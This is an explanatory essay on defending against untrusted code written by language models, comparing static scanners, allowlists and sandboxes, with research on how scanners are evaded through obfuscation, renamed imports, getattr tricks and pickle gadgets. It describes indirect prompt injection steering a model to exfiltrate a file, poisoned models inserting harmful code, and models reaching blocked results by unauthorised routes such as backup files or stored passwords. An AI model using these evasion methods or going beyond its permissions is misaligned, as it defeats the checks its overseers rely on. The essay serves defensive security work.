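# Static Blocklists and Sandboxes for Untrusted Generated Code

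## Untrusted generated code and the two ways to defend against it

Many software products now run code that a language model has just written and no person has read. For example, a user of a data-analysis tool types a question in English, the model writes a short program to answer it, and the tool runs the program and shows the result. Security engineers call such code untrusted, meaning that whoever runs it has no good reason to assume it will do only what it should. One defense is to inspect the code before it runs and reject it if it contains something forbidden. The other is to run it in a sandbox that limits which files, connections and other programs it can reach.

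Take a shop that keeps its sales in one file. The manager asks for the total, and the model writes this:

```python
import csv
with open("sales.csv") as f:
    print(sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in csv.DictReader(f)))
```

The program has to read one file and print one number. It should not open a network connection or start a shell, the command-line program that can run nearly anything else on the machine. This policy is simple to state but harder to enforce, because the defence has to hold for whatever the model writes next time as well as for these three lines. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's red team, staff who attack systems to find security holes, broke into an analytics tool of this kind with a demonstration that asks for the top five countries by sales.

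### Error, injection and unauthorised means

The most mundane reason to distrust generated code is that models make mistakes. The code may contain subtle bugs or security flaws that nobody spots at first, as Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues note in *SandboxEval* (2025). A program meant to total the sales in a file might sort the file and overwrite the original, or fetch exchange rates from a website because the file holds two currencies. Mistakes are relatively easy to defend against because nobody designed them to get past the defence. A program that deletes a file by accident will normally call the standard delete function by name, and a check for that name will find it.

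Prompt injection is a much more serious threat. A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart, so a sentence in a document can act as a command. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta et al., 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the user is the attacker, from indirect injection, where the attacker supplied the web page or database entry that the model processes. In the shop's case, a customer could type an instruction into the comment field of an order. If the tool shows the model a few rows of the file, including that order, the model may write a program that adds up the sales and also sends the file to an outside server.

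Code of that sort has a person with a purpose behind it. The attacker can find out which library the tool uses, read the source of its filter, and adjust the wording until a program gets through. Chhabra and colleagues cite work in which adaptive attacks like this reached a success rate of 50% against eight defences. The designers of those defences aimed them at indirect injection in general, so the figure does not carry over to a blocklist for code. It is still a fair warning about any defence that an opponent can study and try again. The opponent may even be the model's own maker: Rabin and colleagues point out that a malicious developer can train a poisoned model to slip harmful code into its completions. (Some injections have no attacker at all. A badly worded request can override the system's standing instructions by accident, and for the defender that counts as one more kind of mistake.)

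A model that nobody has tampered with and that has made no mistake may still complete its task by means nobody authorised. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards institute NIST, lists this threat under models that game their specifications or pursue misaligned objectives. NIST's announcement of the request refers to actions that harm security "even in the absence of adversarial inputs". Suppose a permission setting stops the shop's program from reading the sales file. A capable model might have the program look for a backup copy, or use a password stored in the machine's settings to query the company's database directly.

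How hard a defence is tested depends on the model. When a defence blocks code the model wrote to finish a task, a tool may well pass the error message back so that the model can write another version. If one library fails to load, trying another that does the same job is ordinary debugging. The model can therefore get past a blocklist without anyone intending it to, and a more skilful model will presumably find more ways to do so.

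Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, takes the idea of a work factor from physical security. The work factor is the effort needed to get around a mechanism compared with the attacker's resources. Their example is a four-letter password, which has 26⁴ = 456,976 possibilities. That may be plenty if the attacker has to type each one at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second can try them all in under half a second. Generated code shifts the balance in the attacker's favor in the same way, because a model can produce variants of a program far faster than a person can. Saltzer and Schroeder caution that nobody can calculate a work factor for many computer protections, because the attacker gets in through an implementation error and there is no reliable estimate of how long it will take to find one.

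A defence that works quite well against mistakes can be nearly worthless against an opponent, and people were complaining about the confusion of the two over fifty years ago. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) was a report to the US Air Force, which wanted users with different security clearances to share one computer. The designers of the commercial systems of the day had assumed a benign environment, and their controls were meant to contain accidents and errors. Saltzer and Schroeder were stricter. They wrote that features that only prevent mistakes may ensure that any breach is probably deliberate, but that it would be wrong to claim such features provide any security. That is perhaps too harsh on a tool that realistically only has to guard against a clumsy model. NVIDIA is slightly less strict about filters for generated code, saying that they reduce opportunistic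 attacks but do not stop a determined adversary.

### Inspection before, confinement during

Both defences use lists. A blocklist forbids the names, calls or patterns on it and permits everything else, while an allowlist permits only the names, calls or destinations on it. For the shop, a blocklist might contain the network libraries and the functions that start a shell, while an allowlist would contain the `csv` library, `open`, `sum`, `print` and a few others. A sandbox can use an allowlist of the network addresses that a program may contact.

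*A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* defines a sandbox as an encapsulation mechanism that imposes a security policy on software components. Of the 101 candidate papers the review collected, 49 used the term "sandbox", but only 14 defined it clearly enough to characterise. An escape happens when code inside the sandbox gains access that the sandbox should have denied.

Inspection has one advantage over monitoring, which is that a program's text is a compact description of everything the program could do, while a monitor observes only a single run. Schneider, Morrisett and Harper conclude in *A Language-Based Approach to Security* (2001) that analysing the text could in principle enforce policies that monitoring cannot, leaving aside undecidability, the mathematical limit on what any checker can determine about programs in general.

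They also worked out what watching can enforce. Write σ for a run of the program, σ[..i] for its first i steps, and Γ for the set of acceptable runs. A mechanism that can only watch a run and stop it can enforce Γ only if Γ is a safety property, which means that every unacceptable run goes irreparably wrong at some definite point:

σ ∉ Γ ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation τ, σ[..i]τ ∉ Γ

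"Opens no connection" passes this test, because nothing the program does after opening a connection undoes the violation, and a sandbox can stop the program just before it opens one. "The output reveals nothing about the sales except their total" fails, because whether information leaks depends on what the program would have printed had the data been different, and a monitor observes only the actual run. "The program finishes eventually" also fails, because a program that is still running might finish later, but a sandbox can enforce a stricter rule instead, such as a ten-second limit. Rules about who may perform which operation on what are all safety properties, and the shop's policy consists of such rules.

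Rabin and colleagues wrote 51 tests that run inside a sandbox and attempt things it may need to block. Nineteen collect information about the system, its directories and the files' metadata. Another 17 create, alter or read files or change their permissions, eight communicate with the outside (one sends an email, another a text message), and seven are destructive or use excessive resources, for example by filling the disk. The shop's program only needs to find and read one file, so a sandbox could deny it nearly all the rest. When the team ran the tests on a working installation of Dyff, a system for assessing AI models, the restrictions mostly held. However, the tests found environment variables that deserved a closer look, since these settings, which a program inherits from whatever started it, often include passwords. The team also reports, on anecdotal evidence only, that individual researchers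 run generated code on their own laptops with little or no protection.

### Authority, and some words with two meanings

Stray code is so dangerous on an ordinary computer because of ambient authority, the power that code has merely because it runs as a certain user. Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), compare it to a world of doors without keys, in which a door opens if the person at it is worthy. Their example is the Unix call `open()`. The caller gives the file's name but no credentials, and the request succeeds or fails. The shop's program can open `sales.csv` because it runs as the manager, and for the same reason it could open the payroll. Schneider and colleagues trace the email viruses of their day to this arrangement. A script inside a message ran with all the recipient's privileges, so it could read the address book and send copies of itself to everyone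 there.

A capability, by contrast, is defined in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary as an "unforgeable ticket" that proves its holder may access the object named on it. Because the ticket both names the object and gives the right to use it, code without the ticket has no way to request the object. For example, the tool could open the sales file itself and pass the program that one open file, without giving it the power to open others. Some programming languages build everything on references of this kind.

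Linux uses the name "capabilities" for a different feature. Linux capabilities, which follow a draft of the POSIX standard for Unix-like systems, split the administrator's power into a fixed set of flags. One flag, CAP_CHOWN, lets a process change the ownership of any file on the system. As Miller and colleagues point out, a fixed set of flags can't express rights over individual files, which are constantly created and deleted. Removing flags from a process is worthwhile, but it doesn't limit the process to a single file such as `sales.csv`.

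The word "namespace" is also ambiguous. Python programmers use it for the table in which the interpreter looks up names such as `open`. Deleting or hiding dangerous entries in that table is name restriction. The code still runs in the same process with the same ambient authority, so the defence works only if the code cannot reach the missing function by another route. A kernel namespace is a Linux feature that gives a process its own view of the machine's files, processes, users or network. The kernel is the core of the operating system, and programs must go through it to use a file or a connection. A process whose network namespace has no route to the outside can call any function and still fail to connect, as long as the kernel works correctly.

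That proviso concerns the trusted computing base, which is all the code that must be correct for the boundary to hold. A smaller base is better, but the trend has been toward larger ones. In 2001, Schneider and colleagues already described operating-system kernels as unmanageably large, with Windows 2000 containing millions of lines of source code.

### The reference monitor and the principles of 1975

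Anderson's report contains the yardstick that security engineers still hold against mechanisms like these. He described a reference monitor, which checks every reference that a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. Whatever hardware and software implements the monitor must meet three requirements:

- it must be tamper-proof;
- it must always be invoked;
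- it must be small enough for people to analyse and test it completely.

Anderson showed how a commercial machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III, failed to meet the requirements for a reference monitor. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, which looked like a reference monitor. But to read or write anything outside that area, a program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended, so the monitor was not always invoked. Counting the operating system as part of the monitor would solve this problem, but the monitor would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The system was not tamper-proof either, since testers had already broken into it several times.

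Inspecting a program before execution is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the monitor always be invoked, because the check runs once, on the text, and the references the program makes afterwards go unchecked. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same requirement a principle, complete mediation, which requires a check on every access to every object. They also advised being suspicious of any scheme that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check. Approving a whole program in advance applies one earlier result to every access the program makes, so it is sound only if the inspector has correctly foreseen everything the program can do.

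Their principle of fail-safe defaults is the most relevant to choosing between an allowlist and a blocklist. They advised basing decisions on permission rather than exclusion, and credited the idea to E. Glaser, who later chaired Anderson's panel. People will make mistakes in writing either list, but mistakes in an allowlist are easier to notice. If whoever writes the shop's allowlist forgets the `csv` library, the program fails at once, the manager complains, and the writer adds the missing entry. But when a blocklist omits one of the several libraries that can open a connection, the program still displays the total, so nobody complains and the gap remains until somebody uses it.

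Testing is a poor way to find such gaps. In Anderson's day, the Air Force employed "tiger teams" to break into its computers, and every known attempt had succeeded. But Anderson argued that if a team failed, the system's security would still be unknown, because the result depends on how good the team was. The security of a blocklist that has stopped every attack in a test suite is unknown for much the same reason.

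The last principle, least privilege, requires every program to run with only the privileges its job needs. It limits the damage from errors as well as attacks, so it is useful whichever of the three pressures matters, and NIST lists it among the measures organisations already apply to AI agents. People often don't apply it. Rabin and colleagues quote an industry survey in which 76% of Docker containers, a common packaging for sandboxed programs, ran with elevated privileges. The shop's program needs permission only to read one file and to print. An ordinary user account grants far more, because an account that can read the sales can usually read the rest of the manager's files as well.

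## Scanners that search code for forbidden patterns

The simplest way to inspect a program before it runs is to search its text. If the shop doesn't want generated programs to see what other files are on the machine, its blocklist would contain `os.listdir`, the Python function that returns the names of the files in a folder. Listing a folder does no damage by itself, so this function is used here as an example in place of those that start a shell or delete files.

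### From text search to syntax tree

Programmers usually write such searches as regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The expression `os\.listdir\(` matches the characters `os.listdir(` anywhere in a file. The backslashes mean that the dot and the parenthesis stand for themselves. A search like this is quick to write and works for any programming language, but it can flag harmless code and miss forbidden calls. It matches a comment that warns against `os.listdir()`, and it misses the same call with a space before the parenthesis, which Python accepts. A careless search for `eval(`, which runs a string as code, also matches a harmless function named `retrieval(`.

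Parsing the program first gets rid of these errors. The parser turns the text into a syntax tree, in which the forbidden call looks roughly like this:

```text
Call
  function:  Attribute "listdir" of Name "os"
  argument:  Constant "."
```

The tree omits comments and spacing, and a forbidden name inside a quoted string appears as a Constant instead of a Call. The tree of the sales program contains one import (`csv`) and five calls (`open`, `print`, `sum`, `float` and `csv.DictReader`). The `open` call has one fixed argument, `"sales.csv"`, and no second argument that would allow writing. A rule can therefore allow `open` for reading that one file and forbid every other use, which would be awkward to express as a text search.

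According to its maintainers at PyCQA, Bandit, an open-source scanner for Python, builds a syntax tree for each file and runs a set of plugins over the tree's nodes. A rule can match imports, calls or attributes. If the shop forbids importing `os`, it blocks most of what a program could do with that library, but it also rejects a program that only checks whether `sales.csv` exists. A rule against calls to `os.listdir` allows that program, but it misses one that stores the function under another name and calls it later. A rule on the attribute would flag any mention of `os.listdir`, whether or not the program calls it.

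Semgrep, which covers many languages, lets people write rules that look like the code they are meant to match. For example, the rule `os.listdir(...)` matches that call with any arguments. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) contrasts both tools with CodeQL, which stores the program in a database and follows data from one function to the next. In this technique, called taint tracking, the scanner marks data from a chosen source and raises an alarm if that data can reach a chosen sink. For the shop, the source would be the sales file and the sink any function that sends data over the network. The legitimate program reads the file but contains no sink, while the program produced by a customer's injected comment in the earlier example sends the file's contents to one.

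GuardDog, a scanner for malicious packages, has searched both syntax trees and text. Datadog built it for PyPI, the Python Package Index, from which Python programmers install each other's code. The company wrote the original code rules for Semgrep and used taint tracking to catch packages that send data out. OpenSSF's *GuardDog* describes a later design that added YARA, a language for matching strings and byte patterns, to find things like base64 text, which encodes arbitrary data as letters and digits. In June, Datadog's *Introducing Guarddog 3.0* (2026) announced that YARA had replaced Semgrep. This was a return from syntax to text patterns, but GuardDog now combines its findings. According to PyPI's *GuardDog* page, a package counts as high risk only if one file contains both a capability, such as network access, and a sign of bad intent, such as a suspicious domain.

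Some scanners apply the same methods to code from language models. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) describes a set of guardrails that includes Meta's CodeShield, which checks such code in eight languages with Semgrep rules and regular expressions.

### Rewriting that keeps the behaviour

All these scanners match patterns in the code, but a programmer can nearly always write code that does the same thing with a different pattern. Rewriting code this way to hide what it does is called obfuscation.

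One class of rewriting changes the strings that many rules look for, such as a web address, a system command or the name of a sensitive file. The string `"sales.csv"` can become `"sales" + ".csv"`, or `bytes.fromhex("73616c65732e637376").decode()`, and the program opens the same file. A scanner can easily join the two halves, but it needs a separate decoder for each encoding, and the code's author can invent a new encoding in a few lines.

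Another way to get past a scanner is to rename a forbidden function. Python lets a program do this as it imports the function, so after `from os import listdir as names`, `names(".")` does the same thing as `os.listdir(".")`. A fairly simple fix is for the scanner to read the imports first, record that `names` stands for `os.listdir`, and substitute the original name at every call.

A scanner can also miss a forbidden function when the code uses equivalent syntax. Python has several ways to fetch a function from a library. For example, `getattr(os, "listdir")` takes the function's name as a string. Its syntax tree contains a call to `getattr` and a Constant, so a rule written for `os.listdir` doesn't match it. Each form needs its own rule, and the forms can be combined.

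The hardest names for a scanner to detect are those the program assembles at run time. In `getattr(os, "list" + "dir")`, the pieces of the name appear in the code. But a program could instead take the function's name from a column heading in the sales file, and then the code alone wouldn't show which function it will call. Flagging every use of `getattr` with a computed name would catch this, but legitimate programs do the same thing, for example to select the column a user asked for.

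| Fragment | Text search | Tree search for the call | Tree search with imports resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| `os.listdir(".")` | match | match | match |
| `# avoid os.listdir()` | false alarm | no match | no match |
| `os.listdir (".")` | missed | match | match |
| `from os import listdir as names` and then `names(".")` | missed | missed | match |
| `getattr(os, "listdir")(".")` | missed | missed | missed without a further rule |
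| `getattr(os, heading)(".")`, with `heading` read from a file | missed | missed | missed |

Malicious packages often use such techniques. In *PyFEX*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) examined 2,961 distinct malicious packages and found that 55.8% encoded part of their contents and 76.8% ran code that they had built or fetched at run time. They also found that Bandit4Mal, a version of Bandit with rules for malicious code, hit 95 parsing errors in the malicious packages and 39 in an equal number of harmless ones. A tool that checks a program just before running it can handle such errors by using the interpreter's own parser and refusing whatever doesn't parse, since that program couldn't have run anyway.

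### How far detection falls

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, measured how much worse a scanner performs when code is rewritten. They used MalwareBench, a collection of 3,190 malicious and 3,368 benign Python packages, and wrote six transformations that leave a package's behaviour intact. Three disguise strings by encoding them, turning them into arrays of numbers, or cutting them up and reassembling them. The others rename imported functions, replace calls with equivalent syntax, and pad the file with useless code. Padding does little against a rule that looks for one call, but it can mislead a detector that relies on statistics about the whole package.

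An optimiser chose which transformations to apply to a malicious package, searching for the combination that most reduced the detector's confidence that the package was malicious. It needed only the detector's score, not knowledge of its inner workings. The optimiser worked in rounds and applied most transformations only once, but it could keep adding padding from round to round because the amount needed for a given detector isn't known beforehand.

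The team tested an older version of GuardDog, 1.7.0, and three detectors that learn from examples. The learned detectors count features of a package, including its uses of 215 sensitive functions and visible traces of obfuscation. To compare the detectors fairly, the team allowed each one to wrongly flag 1% of the benign packages and measured its recall, the share of malicious packages it caught.

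| Detector | Recall on original packages | Recall on rewritten packages |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 6.63% | 1.00% |
| Decision tree | 69.14% | 4.60% |
| Random forest | 90.54% | 12.10% |
| XGBoost | 95.27% | 24.30% |
| XGBoost, retrained on rewritten packages | 95.64% | 86.81% |

XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees, was the best of the learned detectors, but rewriting the packages cut its detection rate from about 95% to about 25%. Its features already included counters for the tricks being tested. These helped only a little, since an XGBoost detector without them caught 14.00% of the rewritten packages. Retraining with rewritten packages among the training examples helped a great deal.

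The 86.81% result shows that a detector can learn to handle kinds of rewriting its makers have anticipated. The team ran the optimiser again against the retrained detector, so the final test used new packages, but the optimiser and the six transformations were the same as in training. The result therefore does not estimate how well the detector would handle a seventh transformation, which an attacker is free to look for. The detector shares this weakness with blocklists, because its protection may not extend beyond the kinds of rewriting in its training set.

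Retraining also made less difference on real uploads. Montaruli and colleagues ran their detectors on everything new on PyPI for 80 days, which included 354 packages known to be malicious. The original XGBoost detector caught 242 of them and the retrained one caught 246, finding six more of the obfuscated packages and two fewer of the plain ones. When they trained the detector on all the rewritten packages, instead of the one-fifth that worked best, it caught only 146.

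GuardDog's 6.63% looks very low for a tool that people use, and other studies measured much higher recall. Wang and colleagues found 77.0%, and Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, found 94.42%. Different false alarm rates explain part of the gap. The precision that Wang and colleagues report implies that GuardDog flagged about 12% of their harmless packages, and Guo and colleagues give a rate of 4.30%. A tool built from yes-or-no rules can't be finely adjusted to bring false alarms down to 1%, so it does badly in a comparison at that level. But false alarms can't explain the whole gap, because GuardDog had higher recall in the study with fewer of them. The packages and the versions of the tool also differed, so I would put little weight on any single recall figure outside the study it came from.

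Guo and colleagues also tried a milder attack, running packages through an off-the-shelf obfuscator not tuned against any particular detector. This lowered GuardDog's recall moderately, from 94.42% to 81.49%. Recall was lower still, at 68.12%, on a set of more recent packages that had not been deliberately rewritten, which suggests that rules go out of date even when nobody targets them.

Having a language model read the code doesn't remove the problem. In the same study, GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, classified ordinary packages with 96.72% accuracy. On obfuscated packages it still caught nearly all the malicious ones, but also flagged 637 of the 1,019 harmless ones. When the researchers gave the model 304 behaviour patterns they had extracted from earlier packages, the false alarms fell to 25. Newer models would probably do better without such help, but they would need to be tested on code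 rewritten to evade them.

Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by running the code. PyFEX, their modified Python interpreter, runs both branches of every condition a program reaches, so a program can't hide malicious behavior by checking whether it is being monitored. If a step would crash, for example because a server no longer exists, PyFEX substitutes a placeholder and continues. A language model then reads the record of the run. This method caught 99.9% of the malicious packages in their test, compared with 71.8% for Bandit4Mal. The 99.9% figure may be slightly too high because the team had first inspected their tool's apparent failures and removed 112 packages from the source collection as harmless, although the collection's maintainers confirmed the corrections. Over 90 days of live PyPI uploads, PyFEX's detector flagged 222 packages, of which 212 were malicious.

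PyFEX takes about 75 seconds to analyze each package, and a payload stays hidden if the program decrypts it with a key that PyFEX can't obtain. The analysis also executes hostile code, so it already requires a sandbox.

### Most alarms are false

Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, only one in six alarms on the live PyPI data pointed to a malicious package. Montaruli and colleagues checked 122,398 releases over the 80 days, and the original XGBoost detector raised 242 true alarms and 1,210 false ones.

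The reason is that malicious packages are rare. Write b for the share of releases that are malicious, r for the detector's recall and f for its false-positive rate. The share of alarms that are true is then

r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

Here b was about 0.0029, r was 0.684 and f was 0.0099, which gives a precision of 0.167, or one in six. The 68% recall is well below the 95% that the same detector reached on MalwareBench, so the benchmark overstated the detector's recall even before anyone attacked it.

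Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of generated programs that are harmful. If one in 10,000 of the shop's programs were harmful, and the detector performed as it did on PyPI, about one alarm in 150 would flag a harmful program.

Raising the threshold helps, but it lets more through. On a second stream of 91,949 releases over 37 days, with 216 malicious packages among them, the team's final detector gave these results:

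| Permitted false-positive rate | Malicious packages caught | Malicious packages missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 20 | 9,152 |
| 1% | 180 | 36 | 781 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 124 | 81 |

PyPI's maintainers can spare about 20 minutes a week for this work. They started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and gave it up two years later because of the false alarms. They would have time to review the roughly two false alarms a day from the strictest setting in the table, but that setting would miss more than half the malicious packages.

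Guo and colleagues looked into where false alarms come from. They describe a typical rule-based scanner with a formula:

malicious(p) = match(r₁, p) ∨ match(r₂, p) ∨ … ∨ match(rₖ, p)

A scanner counts a package as malicious if any one of its rules matches, so adding a rule never removes an alarm, true or false. If 20 rules each misfire independently on 1% of harmless packages, the scanner would flag 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of them. Real rules can be much worse. Bandit4Mal raised alarms over web addresses that were project home pages and links to documentation. More than half of GuardDog's errors came from its rule against running code from a string, which legitimate packages do to read their own version number.

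The rules can't distinguish good uses from bad because the calls are often identical. Guo and colleagues compare a harmless image-processing package with a malicious one that steals a list of the machine's user accounts. Both encode data in base64 and prepare it for a web address. They differ in which data they encode and where they send it.

### Retries

A false alarm does less harm for generated code than on PyPI, because no maintainer has to read anything. The model tries again, and the manager waits a few seconds longer for the total. Some systems build in this retry loop. *STELP* (2026) describes one in which a language model summarises the error messages from a failed run so that the model that wrote the code can fix it. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* covers similar loops that feed a scanner's findings back to the model.

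Unfortunately the loop gives a harmful program several chances too. Suppose a scanner misses a share m of harmful programs, and suppose each new version has the same chance of slipping through, whatever happened to the earlier ones. The chance that at least one of n versions gets through is

1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

XGBoost's recall on the original packages was 95.27%, so m is 4.73% and a single attempt succeeds about once in 21 times. The probability that at least one attempt succeeds is 38% with ten attempts and 91% with 50. On live data, the detector's recall was 68%, and at that rate the probability reaches 85% with only five attempts.

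The formula depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent, so in practice its result will be too high or too low. Montaruli and colleagues measured recall across different packages, not the chance that a rewritten version of one package gets through. If the model keeps calling the forbidden function by its ordinary name, the scanner will catch the fiftieth version as surely as the first. One would expect this from a model that has made a mistake and doesn't realise why its code was rejected. An author who learns from each rejection gets through more often than the formula predicts. The optimiser in the experiment learned this way, using the detector's score as a guide, and raised the miss rate from about 5% to about 76%. A message naming the rule that fired gives a model similar guidance.

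The shop could limit the damage by stopping after two or three attempts, or by rejecting programs without giving a reason. Both measures make the tool worse at recovering from honest errors. They also do little to restrain an outside attacker, who can download Bandit, Semgrep and GuardDog for free and test variants on their own machine, where the shop never sees the ones that fail.

### What scanners are still good for

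Scanning is still useful because it needs no test data and no place to run the code. The detector that Montaruli and colleagues built takes a few hundred milliseconds per package, while Ryan, Ifti and colleagues (2025, *Unveiling Malicious Logic*) needed 75 to 120 minutes to review one malicious package by hand and label its harmful statements.

Scanners can catch deliberate attacks as well as a model's accidents, because many attackers don't disguise their code. Of the 254 malicious packages that Montaruli and colleagues detected in 80 days of live data, only 66 (26%) used any of the obfuscations they had studied, and only 31 used more than one. In the second stream, 40 of the 92 detected packages used some obfuscation. All 40 used base64 or a related encoding, and only one used equivalent syntax to disguise an import.

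I would treat the 26% with some caution, because it covers only packages that a detector caught. Another 100 known malicious packages in the same stream got past both versions of the detector, so the true share was between 19%, if none of those was obfuscated, and 47%, if all of them were. Wang and colleagues found a higher share, 55.8%, for encoding alone, but they removed near-duplicates, so a crude package uploaded hundreds of times counted only once. Under any of these figures, many attackers don't disguise their code.

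Attackers may not have needed to obfuscate their code yet. An earlier study found that 68.6% of malicious packages put their code in `setup.py`, which runs on installation. The figure was 38% among the packages that Montaruli and colleagues detected, and they suggest that attackers are moving their code because scanners check that file. If so, the low rate of obfuscation reflects how few scanners attackers face, and it would rise once scanning became common.

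False alarms are also easier to tolerate when there is less code to scan. Montaruli and colleagues scanned 1,596 releases of packages that one multinational software company uses. Even at the loose 10% setting, the detector raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, a little over one a day. No attack on those packages occurred in that time, so the trial could not measure how many the detector would have caught.

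The shop can also be stricter than PyPI, which can't ban obfuscation outright because some companies use it to protect legitimate products. A program that adds up a column doesn't need obfuscation, so the shop could refuse any program that decodes strings or computes the names of functions, and lose very little. It could go further and replace the blocklist with an allowlist. Some Python sandboxes check a program's syntax tree this way before running it. It is unclear whether coding agents, which run shell commands on a programmer's behalf, have generally moved from blocklists of commands to allowlists.

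An allowlist of names stops encodings and aliases from getting forbidden calls past the scanner, because the scanner no longer has to recognise what is forbidden. But it still accepts or rejects a call by its name, and a permitted library function may be able to do forbidden things when it runs. This is a well-known problem with scanners for saved Python objects.

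## Dangerous calls reached through permitted libraries

Even if the shop's scanner resolves imports, so that renaming `os.listdir` no longer gets it past the blocklist, a generated program can still list the files in the folder. Python's standard `glob` library finds files whose names match a pattern, and `glob.glob("*")` returns nearly the same list as `os.listdir`. The scanner finds no forbidden call because it reads only the program, and the call that reads the folder is inside the library.

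A program can also call `os.listdir` itself through `glob`. The library imports `os` for its own use, and in Python whatever a module imports becomes one of its attributes, so a program can write `glob.os.listdir(".")`. A syntax-tree rule that compares full names misses this call because the full name is now `glob.os.listdir`, but the cruder text search catches it because the characters `os.listdir(` still appear in the program.

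Both are examples of indirect invocation, which means reaching a forbidden function without naming it where the check looks. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two strategies for getting past a blocklist: calling something the list leaves out, as with `glob.glob`, and reaching a listed function through another module, as with `glob.os.listdir`. To stop the first, the shop can add `glob.glob` to its list, but it would also have to add `os.scandir`, `os.walk`, the `pathlib` library and anything else that lists a folder, in every package on the machine. The second has a more general fix, which is for the scanner to refuse any expression that goes through one module to reach another that the program hasn't imported directly. This requires identifying which attributes are modules.

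Security researchers use the word gadget for a permitted library function, like `glob.glob` here, that an attacker can use to perform a forbidden operation.

### Pickle files are small programs

Researchers have measured this weakness most thoroughly in pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. Much of the work concerns AI models, which developers often save as pickles. Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, contained pickle files in March 2025.

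A pickle holds a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the saved object. For a date, they are roughly these:

```text
import  datetime.date
push    the bytes for 31 January 2026
call
stop
```

The first instruction fetches the `date` class by name, the second supplies an argument, and the third calls the class with that argument to produce the date. The same instructions can fetch and call almost any function on the machine. If a file names a function that runs shell commands and supplies a command as the argument, opening the file runs that command. Security researchers have warned about this since 2011.

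Pickle is close to the best case for checking code against a list of names, because it has no loops or conditions and the functions a file uses normally appear by name in its import instructions. A scanner can read these names and look them up. The open-source scanners PickleScan and ModelScan do this with blocklists. PyTorch, a popular library for building models, has a "weights-only" loader that instead rejects any function outside a fixed allowlist.

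Kellas and colleagues built a file to demonstrate each of their two strategies. The first wrote to disk with `pathlib` instead of the blocked function `open`, and ModelScan accepted it because its list didn't cover `pathlib`. The second ran a shell command through a PyTorch module that had imported `os`. ModelScan accepted this file too, because the PyTorch module was permitted and ModelScan didn't check what it had imported. The team also tried ModelTracer, which loads a file and records the resulting system calls. It caught the shell command, but only after the command had run, and it missed the first file because it doesn't treat writing to disk as malicious.

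### A search for gadgets

The problem is more serious because gadgets are not rare. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) presents PickleCloak, a tool that looks for them in Python's standard library and in NumPy, SymPy and Pandas, which people who work with data usually have installed.

The tool first picks out every function that contains a dangerous call, such as one to `eval`. That gave about 1,800 candidates, most of them useless to an attacker because the dangerous call always receives the same harmless argument or one the attacker can't influence. To find the useful ones, the tool draws a graph of how data moves through each function. An assignment `w = E` adds an arrow to `w` from every variable in the expression `E`, and a call adds an arrow from its arguments to the function it calls. The tool keeps a candidate only if a path leads from its parameters to the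 critical argument of the dangerous call. Take a function that sets `path = folder.strip()` and then calls `os.listdir(path)`. Its graph runs

folder → path → os.listdir

so whoever calls the function decides which folder it lists.

This left 447 candidates. The team checked 150 of them by hand, and all had a real path. Eight of 150 discarded functions also looked exploitable. The tool typically missed these because it examines one function at a time, and the data travelled through an object's fields from one method to another.

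For each candidate, the language model DeepSeek-V3 then wrote a short test program that tried to use the candidate for something harmless but visible, such as creating a marker file. PickleCloak rejected programs that used the obvious forbidden names, ran the rest, and checked for the marker. If a program failed, the model received the error message and tried again. This produced 104 working gadgets. The team found another 29 by hand, 13 of them through dangerous calls they hadn't thought to search for.

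Of the resulting 133 gadgets, 68 can run arbitrary code, 33 can read files and 26 can write them. A few reach the network or help other gadgets work, and some do more than one of these things. Over half are in Python's standard library, so refusing third-party packages would still leave most of them. Many belong to profilers and debugging tools, which are designed to run whatever code the caller supplies. The list also includes `read_csv`, the Pandas function for loading tables, because it will read any file the program names. A shop that keeps its sales in a CSV file would use the same function to load them.

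Liu and colleagues put each gadget in a pickle and submitted the files to four scanners. Three scanners missed all or nearly all of the gadgets, and the best, an online service from the security company Protect AI, missed 89%. These rates are less surprising given that the team counted a function as a gadget only if it was absent from the scanner's blocklist. The total of 133 gadgets is more informative, and it is best read as a minimum because the gadgets came from only four sources and the search couldn't follow data from one function to another.

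Hugging Face's own scanner shows the user any function name that is on neither its blocklist nor its allowlist and leaves the decision to them. Liu and colleagues doubt that this helps, because people get used to the warnings when harmless models also import unlisted functions, and because many gadgets have harmless-looking names.

### Files that the scanners could not open

A scanner also has to find the pickle before it can read any names. Models are often archived or compressed, sometimes both, and the library that loads them unpacks everything automatically. Liu and colleagues found 22 such loading paths in five libraries and tested each one with a pickle containing the most recognisable payload they could think of, a direct call to the standard function for shell commands. All four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22 paths.

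They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error on a file that the real loader would accept. Seven worked against all four scanners. In one case, two scanners shared a search routine that skipped the first position in the file, so a file with a function's name there caused an exception. Treating a crash as a rejection would block these files, but it would also block some damaged but harmless ones.

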